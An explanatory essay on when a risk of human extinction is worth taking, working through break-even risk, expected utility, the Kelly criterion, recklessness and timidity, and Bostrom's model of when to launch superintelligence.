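# When a Risk of Human Extinction Is Worth Taking, and Whether Safer Options Exist

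## The choice between a gamble and a safer option

An existential gamble is an action that offers a large benefit but could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The first test of a nuclear weapon is a standard historical example, and much of the recent writing concerns advanced AI. Decision theorists, moral philosophers and economists have asked how high a risk would be worth accepting, and their answers range from almost zero to more than 90%.

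In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a small choice with the same structure. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. There are two other drugs, one that would cure John completely and one that would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. It seems clear that she ought to prescribe the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better for him.

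That verdict means people should not always choose the option most likely to turn out best, since the relieving drug has no chance of doing so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, Jill would deserve blame for prescribing one of the unknown drugs even if John recovered. By the same reasoning, if humanity survived a gamble, that would not show the gamble had been worth taking.

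### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that extinction alone would be too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Either could be about as bad as extinction. Extinction also has to be premature to count, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does.

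Views differ on how bad premature extinction would be. It would be enormously bad if the goodness of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Greaves finds it less clear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

Refusing an existential gamble may itself be dangerous, unlike choosing Jill's safe drug. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to build AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over time, whereas surgery concentrates the danger in a few hours.

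Background hazard is the yearly chance of death or extinction that continues while nobody takes the gamble. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from taking it. A background hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century, which is more than a transition risk of 5%. A safer option is an available alternative with a lower total chance of existential catastrophe than the gamble, so refusing the gamble is a safer option only if the hazard that accumulates afterwards is smaller than the risk avoided.

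### Expected utility

The standard way to compare such options is to give each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good or how preferred the outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each of its possible outcomes multiplied by that outcome's probability, then summed:

EU(option) = Σ probability(outcome) × utility(outcome)

Under the theory, the chooser should take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility need not mean money or self-interest, so a parent who dies to save their child can be maximising expected utility.

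For Jackson's case, the encyclopedia assigns a utility of +100 to a cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to John's death, and makes the two unknown drugs equally likely to be the cure. Prescribing either unknown drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for the safe drug.

These numbers must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If walking dry without the umbrella is worth 10, carrying it 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so the walker should take it. If the same outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving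 it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Two people can likewise agree that a successful gamble is better than refusing, and that refusing is better than extinction, but disagree about whether to gamble because they differ on how much better each outcome is.

### The break-even risk

The break-even risk is the chance of catastrophe at which the gamble and its best alternative are equally good. Suppose that catastrophe is worth 0, a successful gamble is worth B, and forgoing the gamble is worth A, with B greater than A. If the gamble ends in catastrophe with probability p, its expected utility is

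(1 − p) × B + p × 0 = (1 − p)B

and it beats forgoing when (1 − p)B > A, which rearranges to

p < 1 − A/B

If A = 1 and B = 4, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A gamble with a 50% chance of catastrophe then has an expected utility of 2, twice that of forgoing it.

Now let forgoing carry its own 10% chance of catastrophe. Its value falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the break-even risk rises to 1 − 0.9/4, or 77.5%. (The calculation takes B to be the value of success after any remaining hazards.) The extra danger in forgoing has moved the threshold by only two and a half points, but it matters far more when success is worth little more than a safe refusal:

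| Value of success, if a safe refusal is worth 1 | Break-even risk when forgoing is safe | Break-even risk when forgoing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 75% | 77.5% |
| 35 | 97.1% | 97.4% |

In the top row, the gamble's only benefit is escape from the background hazard, so the acceptable risk equals that hazard. This is the position of someone who cares only about the total chance of catastrophe. Anyone who values success more highly will sometimes accept a gamble that is more dangerous than refusing it, so on this theory the safer option can be the worse one.

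The ratio of 35 in the bottom row comes from Bostrom, who counts years of life for people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, so an immediate launch would lengthen their expected lives if the risk of annihilation were below about 97%. In a note to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that any judgment about which timeline is best all things considered would have to include other important factors. The obvious one is future generations. If forgoing the gamble would preserve most of what humanity could ever achieve, A is close to B, and the break-even risk is close to the risk of extinction without the gamble. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the ratio of A to B.

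Setting catastrophe at 0 is a convention, since adding the same amount to every utility never changes the expected-utility ranking. If catastrophe is worth C, the condition becomes

p < (B − A)/(B − C)

In Jackson's case this gives (100 − 90)/(100 + 100), or 5%, so Jill should try an unknown drug only if its chance of killing John is below 5%. For the walker, the break-even risk of rain is 50% on the original numbers and about 67% on the revised ones. The forecast of 60% lies between them, so revising the numbers reversed the advice.

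### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that a single chooser, who knows the probabilities, chooses once between only two options. It also assumes that extinction has a finite value and that the chooser has no aversion to risk beyond what the utilities already include. Most disputes about existential gambles begin when someone drops one of these assumptions.

Decision theorists call a choice one "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are known, and one "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), fair dice and coins are nearly the only clear examples of known probabilities, and treating a real decision as a choice under risk is a deliberate simplification. The simplification is sometimes harmless. If experts can say only that a gamble's risk lies between 60% and 90%, the gamble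 is still worth taking when the break-even risk is 97%, because the whole range falls below it, but the range doesn't settle the choice when the break-even risk is 75%.

The assumption of a single choice weakens one of the usual arguments for expected utility. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, distinguishes two such arguments. The first uses the law of large numbers to show that, over a long enough series of independent risky choices, a person who maximises expected value will almost certainly do better than a person who follows any given rival rule. An existential gamble allows no such series, because losing prevents any further choices. The second argument starts from axioms about consistent preference and proves that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. This argument doesn't require repeated choices, so the case for using expected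 utility in a one-off gamble with extinction has to rest mainly on the axioms.

One of those axioms, continuity, is close to the claim that a break-even risk exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states that, for any three prospects ranked from best to worst, there is some probability at which a lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If success is the best prospect, forgoing the gamble is the middle one and extinction is the worst, the break-even risk is the chance of extinction in that lottery. The entry's version of the axiom differs slightly from the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

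A person who thinks extinction infinitely bad must reject the axiom. If forgoing the gamble is perfectly safe, they will accept no risk of extinction at all. But if forgoing it also carries some risk, this view no longer helps them choose. Among the known problems with infinite values, Tarsney lists the result that two options with any positive chance of the same infinite loss are equally bad, even if one chance is far larger. A gamble with a 50% risk of extinction would then be no worse than a refusal with a 10% risk.

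Expected utility theory allows some aversion to risk, since a chooser may assign less than double the utility to a doubling of welfare, but it forbids any further caution. Suppose that every death counts equally and that deaths simply add up. The theory then forbids preferring a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die, because the expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. The encyclopedia's entry on risk treats this preference, a disproportionate wish to avoid large disasters, as morally reasonable. An opponent of existential gambles may want to express the same wish, but the two-option formula cannot represent it.

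The restriction to two options is the easiest to lift in principle. In practice, decision-makers can often postpone an action or try a smaller version of it. The gamble must then be better than the best alternative, which may be much better than refusal. Postponement also makes timing matter, because the transition risk may fall during the wait while the background hazard accumulates.

### Losses that cannot be undone

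Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes existential disasters from what he calls endurable ones. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that calling a disaster endurable does not mean it is acceptable.

The break-even risk depends on how bad the worst outcome is. In the earlier gamble, success is worth 4 and a safe refusal is worth 1. If the worst outcome is a collapse worth 0.5, from which humanity recovers, the break-even risk rises from 75% to about 86%. If the worst outcome is a lasting tyranny much worse than extinction, with a value of −4, the break-even risk falls to 37.5%.

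The permanence of a loss is hard to establish even after it happens. In Greaves's example, people living through the first years of a global totalitarian takeover could not be sure that it would last, so they could not be sure that it was an existential catastrophe. Before the event, people can only estimate the chance that a loss will be permanent.

The formula also leaves out irreversibility. Someone who declines a gamble today can often take it later, but someone who takes it and loses has no later choice. This is a reason to value refusal more highly than its immediate results suggest. How much more is unclear, because waiting is also irreversible for the people who die before the benefit comes.

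### Rational and permissible

An agent can use a break-even risk to work out which choice would serve its aims, given its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A ruler who cared only about his own lifespan could satisfy every axiom while risking everyone else's life to extend his own, so calling his choice rational in this sense does not defend it.

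A developer's beliefs could be at fault as well as his aims. Suppose he puts the risk of a project at 5%, but the available evidence supports 80%, and the break-even risk is 75%. The project ought to go ahead relative to his beliefs, but not relative to the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether only one of these is the real sense of "ought" or both are legitimate.

Philosophers can also treat expected utility directly as a theory of what is morally permitted, where utilities represent the strength of the reasons for each outcome. But some of what matters morally about a risk does not seem to depend on the outcomes or their probabilities. The encyclopedia's entry on risk compares a man who drops a brick onto a passer-by from a tall building with a man who drops one without checking whether anybody is below. The second man is less likely to injure someone, but that is not the whole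 moral difference between them. Consent also matters. A heart patient may accept a 50% chance of dying in surgery for the chance of a much longer life, but a surgeon who operated at the same odds without asking would wrong the patient even if the operation succeeded.

The distribution of risk raises a similar problem. Minimizing expected deaths would mean exposing one person to a 90% chance of death rather than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1. Many people would think that unfair to the one person.

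A moral theory based on rights avoids these results but has a different problem. If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk of death by others, nobody could drive a car through a town where other people live, so some imposed risks must be permissible. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that allowing risks below a certain probability is hard to reconcile with a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the common versions of the main moral theories offer no satisfactory criterion for deciding which risks are permissible.

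## Taking every gamble with a higher expected value

One simple rule is to take the option with the highest expected value, even if it could lead to extinction. The calculation is the same as for expected utility, except that the numbers measure how good the outcomes are, so saving twice as many lives counts as twice as good. A person who follows this rule is risk-neutral.

Being more cautious means saving fewer people over many ordinary rescues. Suppose that a rescuer can save 400 people for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average. Across 100 separate choices like this, a rescuer who always gambles saves about 45,000 people, compared with 40,000 for one who always takes the certain option, and has less than a 0.1% chance of saving fewer.

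An existential gamble offers no such series, so the case for taking it rests on consistency instead.

### The argument from consistency

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) state two of the principles behind expected utility. Transitivity means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Under the sure-thing principle, A is better than B if it is at least as good supposing that some event happens, and better supposing that it does not.

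The sure-thing principle rules out the natural attitude of refusing a small risk of extinction when humanity is safe but taking the same gamble when humanity will probably die out anyway. Suppose people can keep a modest future for certain, or accept a 1% risk of extinction to gain a splendid one. They refuse because humanity is safe and they don't want to endanger it. Now suppose an asteroid has a 90% chance of destroying the Earth before either future can begin. Refusing the gamble then gives a 10% chance of the modest future, and taking it gives a 9.9% chance of the splendid one. They accept because survival is already so unlikely.

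But the asteroid should make no difference. If it hits, both options end the same way. If it misses, people face the original choice, where they preferred to refuse. By the sure-thing principle, they should make the same choice with or without the asteroid threat.

People who break the principle can lose money for nothing. *On expected utility, part 2* describes someone who pays to exchange one lottery ticket for another before a coin toss, then pays to change back if the coin lands heads. They have a 50% chance of wasting two dollars. In the same way, the people under the asteroid could pay to sign up for the gamble while the asteroid approached, and pay again to cancel if it missed.

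This argument does not work against someone who refuses the gamble in both cases. They may think the splendid future is less than about 1% better than the modest one, so a 1% risk is too high by their own standards. The axioms let people assign any utilities they like. To show that such a person is mistaken, a defender of expected value also needs the moral premise that additional benefits keep their full value however many there already are.

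Utilitarians have a reason to accept that premise. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving a thousand lives by a given amount is a thousand times as good as improving one life by that amount. Giving priority to the badly off, or treating equality as a further good, does not by itself put an upper limit on value. Someone who holds such a theory and refuses a gamble with a higher expected value is giving up a prospect that ranks higher on their own theory.

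### Small risks that accumulate

Anyone who maximises expected utility will accept some risk of extinction for even a small benefit. If an option would raise the value of everything they care about by 1%, their break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.01, or just under 1%. Some people have argued from this that a society of rational agents would eventually exterminate life.

The argument starts from the chance of three in a million that some accounts give for the first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere. People who feared losing the war faced a much larger chance of dying or living under enemy rule, so a risk that small seemed worth taking. If someone accepts a similar risk once a century, the expected time to extinction is about 333,000 centuries (1 divided by 0.000003), or 33 million years. If faster technological change makes the number of such gambles double every century, people will take 333,000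 of them in less than 2,000 years. The series ends in extinction even if nobody is careless or malicious and each person who accepts a gamble judges it correctly by their own values.

The argument also includes reasons to reject the obvious solutions. Settling other planets may not help, because the speed of light limits how fast people can spread, and the destructive power of weapons could grow faster. Defences would have to work almost perfectly for as long as life lasted. Ending war would remove only some of the wagers, since people also take risks for knowledge and comfort. Aggressive groups might also displace peaceful ones. Concern for other people makes no difference, because if a wager would improve everyone's life by 1%, all of those improvements count in its favour. A single world authority could forbid the wagers, but creating one would itself be dangerous and hard to reverse.

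The point about concern for others holds only if future people don't count. Suppose a new technology makes one generation's lives 1% better and has no lasting effect. If only that generation counts, the break-even risk is about 1%. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 generations of the same size and welfare, and all of them count, the benefit is one millionth of what extinction would destroy, so the break-even risk falls to about one in a million. Supporters of the argument answer that people discount the distant future because they cannot foresee how their choices will affect it, and that evolution favours the selfish. The evolutionary claim is doubtful, since natural selection favours traits that leave surviving descendants, and those often include care for others.

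Other critics deny that the risks would continue at the same rate. A defence that worked two times out of three would cut a risk of three in a million to one in a million. A civilisation spread across many stars would be harder to destroy, and physics may allow only a limited number of ways to destroy it. Some critics add that a gamble with less at stake is almost always available. Whether humanity could survive indefinitely on these assumptions depends on how quickly the risks shrink.

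### When repetition makes ruin certain

If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving the first n gambles is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that the gamble in question is fatal. Provided that no single gamble is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving an endless series is above zero exactly when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … adds up to a finite number.

One half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p). The chance of survival is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. The other half uses the fact that the chance of at least one disaster is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If the risks have a finite sum, then from some point onwards the remaining risks add up to less than 1, which leaves a positive chance of surviving all of them. Only finitely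 many gambles come before that point, so people have a positive chance of surviving those too.

If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, the sum of the risks over all centuries is infinite. The chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 centuries, and about 0.004% after 1,000. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the sum is only 2%, and humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving for ever. But if the risk falls too slowly, the chance of survival still approaches zero. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit, although the chance of survival is still about 87% after a million centuries.

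Expected value can rise with every gamble even as extinction becomes likely. Suppose each gamble has a 1% chance of ending humanity and otherwise makes the whole future 2% more valuable. Each one then multiplies expected value by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098. After a hundred gambles, expected value has grown by a factor of about 2.65, but the chance that humanity has survived is only 37%.

So the claim that rational agents would exterminate life requires both an endless supply of acceptable wagers and risks that shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. The risks may not be independent either, because whether physics allows an unlimited number of ways to destroy civilisation does not change from one century to the next. If there is a 10% chance that the dangers eventually run out, humanity may have almost a 10% chance of surviving for ever, however bad its prospects are otherwise. Even if humanity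 refuses every gamble, it has a chance of surviving for ever only if the background hazard shrinks fast enough for its sum to be finite.

### Double or nothing

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen put a far more dangerous wager to Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried first agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and said he felt very strongly that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

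Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths could never interact, because otherwise people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, in which case the copy would not double the value. He also asked how anyone could know that these were the real odds. Caveats aside, he did not dispute Cowen's conclusion that he would keep playing. When Cowen asked whether this would lead him into nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

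If a second Earth doubles the value of the world, the break-even risk is 50%, so a 49% risk is just acceptable to a risk-neutral player. Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |
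| 100 | about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, since there is always some chance of an enormous prize. It fails if the game never ends, because the chance of surviving is then zero and so is the expected value. Even someone who is happy to accept terrible odds has no best time to stop, because stopping after eleven rounds has a higher expected value than stopping after ten, and the same is true of every later round. A player who follows the rule at every step therefore never stops, which has the lowest expected value of any plan.

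A defender can say that real games end. A player who follows the rule would then continue until the last round, which in a game of a hundred rounds means near-certain extinction for an expected gain of about six Earths. Some utilitarians will accept this, but anyone who cannot has a reason to doubt risk neutrality, even if they find the argument from consistency persuasive.

When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024, he said Bankman-Fried was willing to bet life on Earth on a coin flip. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reported the remark. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had no right to use the customer funds that his trading firm spent, an objection that doesn't depend on the odds of his bets.

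### Staking only part of what one has

Gamblers and investors avoid ruin by betting only part of their money. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, tells them how much. It selects the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and so the rate at which wealth grows in the long run. If a bet pays even money and wins with probability p, a bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time has a growth rate per bet of

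g(f) = p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1. At odds of 51%, the bettor should stake 2% of their wealth.

A bettor who follows this advice still has about 82% of their money after ten losses in a row. Over 10,000 bets, a typical bettor multiplies their wealth by about seven. Staking 4% each time reduces the growth rate to almost zero, and with larger stakes the bettor's wealth tends to shrink, even though its expected value is higher. Someone who stakes everything on each bet has the highest expected wealth but will almost certainly go bankrupt. Nearly all of that expected wealth comes from the tiny chance of winning every bet.

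Unlike the rescuer's hundred choices, each of these bets risks the winnings from earlier bets. Gains therefore multiply instead of adding up, and one total loss wipes out everything. A rule that works well over many separate stakes can make ruin almost certain when the bettor keeps reinvesting the same stake.

*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* treats how much to bet as a matter of preference, and suggests that most people would be content betting between a fifth and a half of the Kelly amount. It contrasts this with the all-in betting that Bankman-Fried and his colleague Caroline Ellison endorsed. Ellison said most people decline such bets because their utility is closer to the logarithm of their wealth. A donor who thinks the millionth life saved matters as much as the first does not have that reason to bet less, so the Kelly criterion does not refute risk neutrality about lives.

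The Kelly criterion protects bettors by keeping something in reserve, but the player in Cowen's game cannot stake 2% of the Earth. The only possible values of f are 0 and 1. Losing at f = 1 leaves zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the criterion rules out playing even with a 99.9999% chance of winning a million Earths. If refusing also carries a risk of extinction, both options score minus infinity and the criterion gives no way to choose between them. The view that extinction is infinitely bad has the same problem.

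### Recklessness and timidity

Each step in Cowen's game raises expected value, but together the steps make the Earth's survival unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas show that steps much more attractive than a bet with a 51% chance of winning can still lead to almost certain loss. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the prize in years is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance of receiving it is less than one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die without gaining any time.

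*The Lifespan Dilemma*, a forerunner of this example, uses even smaller steps. For one penny, a person can trade an 80% chance of a vast lifespan for a 79.99992% chance of an incomparably longer one. After about 4.4 million trades, each with the same proportional loss, their chance of survival would be below 1%.

According to Beckstead and Thomas, every theory of how to value such prospects must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

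- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is a larger finite payoff such that the small chance of it is better than the first payoff for certain.
- **Timidity.** For any percentage reduction, however small, there is some payoff and some probability such that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for reducing the probability by that percentage.
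- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A person who maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. They would give up a guaranteed million years of human flourishing for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently long future. A timid person would refuse this gamble, but at some point they would also refuse even a slight increase in the risk of extinction, however much longer or better the future would be if humanity survived. That seems wrong to anyone who thinks a much longer period of flourishing would be much better.

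Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a problem for timidity with a machine that has a 10% chance of being activated and would then save 1,000 lives. A new design saves 10,000 lives instead, but fails 1% of the time, in which case it saves 999. This seems a clear improvement. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves an astronomical number of people when it works and nobody when it fails. The chance that it saves anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory might imply that no number of lives could compensate for the lost 0.1 percentage points. If so, it must also imply that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, or that "better than" is not transitive.

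Timid theories that put a ceiling on value also give implausible verdicts about some coin tosses. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life would bring someone close to the ceiling, and that they must choose between two tosses. In the first, heads gives them those ten billion years and tails gives them an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives them 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails gives them two hours of misery. The extra years add almost nothing so near the ceiling, so the theory implies that they should choose the first toss to avoid risking a second hour of misery. Such a theory can also make the importance of helping people today depend on what happened in other galaxies. If enough good things have happened there, total value may already be close to the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of the world's poorest billion people would hardly matter.

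One could try to keep value unlimited but ignore extreme outcomes whose chance falls below some threshold. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a person planning Cowen's game in advance would agree to 17 rounds, which they would have about a one in 94,000 chance of surviving, and refuse the eighteenth. If the same person decided one round at a time, each bet would have a 51% chance of success, far above the threshold, so they would never stop. Beckstead and Thomas make the related objection that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

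Recklessness conflicts with the equally plausible principle that a prospect cannot be better than every one of its possible outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble, which Cowen had in mind, gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected utility would therefore trade any prize they won for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected utility.

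Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite rewards. They prefer a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to a good outcome for certain, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff, which is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a finite utopia but spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to produce infinite value. The search can never succeed, but they continue because they can never be certain that it will fail.

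This obsession need not favour existential gambles today, because a civilisation that flourishes for a long time is more likely to find an infinite good, if one exists, than one that destroys itself. Beckstead and Thomas therefore think that a reckless person and someone concerned only with finite benefits might agree about many present choices. Their reasons would still be very different, since the reckless person would value preventing climate change mainly because it preserved the chance of an infinite future.

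Being unsure which theory is right doesn't easily prevent recklessness either. Suppose someone ranks prospects by expected utility, has some confidence in several theories that do the same, and always prefers one option to another when every theory ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if any of these theories is reckless, the person's own preferences must be reckless too, however little confidence the person has in that theory. The person could avoid this by following only the theory they find most credible, but they would then ignore all the others, including any reasons they provide for avoiding extinction.

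## The case that doing nothing is already fatal

Cowen's game and the devil's tickets make a near-certain loss look attractive only by offering astronomically large prizes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for tolerating similar risks for a much smaller prize, a long and healthy life for people who are already alive. He starts from the fact that they will all die anyway.

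### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. A healthy person who refuses to play loses nothing, so even a small chance of death is a bad bet. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because refusing superintelligence does not keep anyone safe. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year. He therefore prefers the comparison with a heart patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

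The 170,000 daily deaths count against refusing to build superintelligence only if success would prevent them. If superintelligence only made people richer, the deaths would happen either way. Bostrom expects that it could cure all diseases, restore old people to youthful health, and help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

"Everyone dies" also means different things in the two slogans. Without superintelligence, people alive today die at different times, and others take their place. In the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, everyone dies at once and nobody comes after them. This difference matters a great deal on an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom leaves it out of his argument because he adopts a person-affecting view.

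Bostrom states this limit in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". "Mundane" means that he also sets aside matters such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds. In the discussion below the online version, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out separately.

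### The go/no-go model

In the paper's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. The average person now has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and half the world's population is younger than about 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, people would die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

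These figures give a break-even risk of about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). At a risk of exactly 97%, people would almost certainly die at once, and they could expect 42 more years on average only because of the 3% chance of living for 1,400 years.

The more general version allows for a change in the quality of life:

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here p is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after it. Bostrom gives these break-even risks:

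| Value of a year after success, if a year now is worth 1 | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 93.3% |

In the right-hand column, success adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be untreatable. The break-even risk then falls to 33%, unless life also becomes much better. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. Bostrom calls the 1,400 figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people today.

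The other assumption is that the worst outcome is a quick death. Some critics reply that people could end up worse off than dead, such as in permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. If the bad outcome is a life as long as the good one, and as bad as the good one is good, it is worth −1,400, and the break-even risk is (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 1,400), or about 49%.

### When later years are worth less

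So far every year of life has counted equally, so 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way. Few would toss a coin that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, and some would still refuse if heads also paid $10,000.

He represents this with a curvature parameter, γ. The utility of L more years is proportional to L^(1 − γ), so every year has the same value if γ is 0, and later years add less the higher γ is. Studies in health economics typically give values between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as the middle case.

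Bostrom applies this curvature to his models of when to launch, and does not work out what it does to the 97%. The calculation is short. Since death is worth 0, the break-even risk becomes

1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ)

The following figures are derived from this formula and do not appear in the paper:

| Curvature in life-years (γ) | Break-even risk for 1,400 years | Break-even risk for 60 years | Break-even risk for doubling one's remaining life |
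|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 18% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 7% |

At the paper's middle value of γ, which measures risk aversion, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 93%, but at γ = 0.9 it falls to 30%. When γ reaches 1, utility becomes the logarithm of life-years. Immediate death is then infinitely bad, so no risk is acceptable, just as a bettor following the Kelly criterion never stakes everything.

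Readers can use the last column to test the middle value against their own preferences. A person whose γ is 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling their remaining years. Someone who would accept no more than 7% has a γ of about 0.9, and should accept at most a 30% risk in return for 1,400 years. The health studies could be right about ordinary medical choices, but nobody has experience choosing between lifespans of several centuries, so applying the same curvature to them is a guess.

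Impatience lowers the break-even risk much further than a curvature of 0.26 does. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today and the 40 years about 18, which puts the break-even risk at 44%. Adding a curvature of 0.26 reduces it to 35%. Bostrom's tables, which cover only a few levels of risk, fit this pattern. With no discounting and no prospect of making AI safer, he finds that launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk. With 3% discounting, it is still best at a 20% risk, but at 50% the best choice is never to launch. The discount rate reflects only a preference for having good things sooner, because the model already includes the chance of dying before they arrive. Someone who values a happy year equally whenever it comes therefore has no reason to discount.

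### Who gains from acting early

An average of 40 remaining years includes people with much more or less time left. On life-years alone, someone with ten years left breaks even at a risk of 99.3% if success gives 1,400 years, and someone with 70 years left breaks even at 95%. The gap is much wider when the benefit is smaller. If success adds 20 years to each life, the older person breaks even at 67% and the younger at 22%, so a 50% risk would be worth taking for the older person but not the younger one.

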